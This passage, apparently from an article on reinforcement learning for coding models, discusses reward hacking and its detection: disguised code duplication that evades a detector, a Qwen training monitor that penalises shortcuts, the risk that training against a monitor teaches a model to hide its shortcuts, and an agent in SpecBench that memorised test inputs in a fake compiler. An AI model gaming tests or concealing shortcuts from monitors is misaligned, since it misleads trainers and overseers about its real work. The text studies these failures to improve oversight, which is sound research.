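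Adding more terms doesn't prevent this, because each has its own loopholes. In the example above, renaming candidate B's variable from `emails` to `found` could avoid the duplication penalty. Three of the four copied lines would then differ from the originals, so a detector that looks for exact copies would report nothing. The disguised copy would score 0.88, higher than the shared function, although it is no easier to maintain than B. If even one attempt did this by chance, GRPO would start making it more common.

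Masud and colleagues recommend watching for a reward that keeps rising while accuracy does not. They also suggest removing each component in turn to see whether the component improves the final result or only the combined reward.

### Monitoring how a model solves its tasks

A monitor can check how the model arrived at its patch as well as the patch itself. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team used during reinforcement learning. It examines each attempt's record of commands, network use and edits for signs that the model took a shortcut, such as looking up an existing solution. The trainer then penalises the part of the attempt where this happened. After each stretch of training, an agent reviews a sample of new attempts, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list of patterns the monitor checks for.

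The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. On average:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The monitored model passed the tests less often, so a trainer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored one. In the unmonitored run, the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, even though the pass rate could stay high.

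These figures probably overstate how often the monitored model solved tasks without shortcuts. The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to label solutions as clean, so a solution counts as clean if the monitor misses its shortcut. Training against the monitor could teach the model to use shortcuts it misses. Even so, the rise in clean solutions is hard to explain by concealment alone, since the unmonitored model had no incentive to conceal shortcuts and still solved far fewer tasks without a detected one.

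The monitor looks only for cheating, and a model can write tangled or incomplete code without cheating.

### The case for renewing verifiers

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. The model may learn to exploit the verifier, or it may become so good that nearly all of its attempts get the same score. Either way, the reward no longer guides training, so the team argues that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model.

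The monitoring experiment supports only part of this argument. It compared a model trained with a monitor that the team kept updating to one trained without a monitor, so it shows that monitoring helps but not how much the updates contributed. A fairer test would add a third model, trained with the original list of patterns throughout, and check all three for shortcuts with a method that none of them had encountered in training.

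A new version of a verifier can also be worse than the last. The team revised the instructions for its whole-repository grader five times. The grader picked the best of up to four programs 57.9% of the time with the first revision and 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth added more detailed rules and lowered the figure to 59.6%. The team detected the drop because it compared every version with the projects' original tests. Without a fixed standard, a developer can't know whether a rising reward means a better model or a more lenient verifier.

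### Held-out measures

A held-out measure is a check that plays no part in the reward. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built one for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a specification and tests of individual features. Hidden tests then use the same features in combination:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

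For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though none reached zero. Larger programs had larger gaps, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

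Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent can build two features honestly and still make a mistake in how they interact. One agent did hack the reward, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The visible tests overrate the program in both cases, so the distinction matters to a trainer mainly when choosing a remedy.

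Measures like this can show that a reward has stopped working even if nobody has identified how the model is exploiting it, so they are a better check on a renewed verifier than the verifier's own scores. To check the three qualities, a trainer could hold out a follow-up change to each program and a checklist of requirements written by someone who hasn't seen the reward.

A held-out measure can't replace renewal, because it detects a problem without correcting it. If the trainer adds it to the reward, it is no longer held out. Repeatedly using it to choose between model versions also gradually favours those that happen to score well on it. Held-out tasks eventually need replacing too, because they become too easy or leak into training data.

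### Human audits

People can notice faults that no existing check covers. They can't grade every attempt, but an audit needs only a sample. If a model uses a trick in 5% of its attempts, a reviewer who reads 60 random ones has a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model uses the trick in only 0.56% of attempts, the chance falls to 29%. Reviewers should therefore also read attempts whose reward is unusually high and those on which the verifiers disagree.

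Audits can also show whether a model judge shares people's preferences, but they need to test how it compares individual attempts, because reinforcement learning depends on those comparisons. On 671 web-page tasks, the Qwen team found that its rubric-based judges ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when people and a judge each compared two individual pages, they agreed only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may account for some of the disagreement. A judge that ranks models well could therefore still give many individual attempts the wrong reward.
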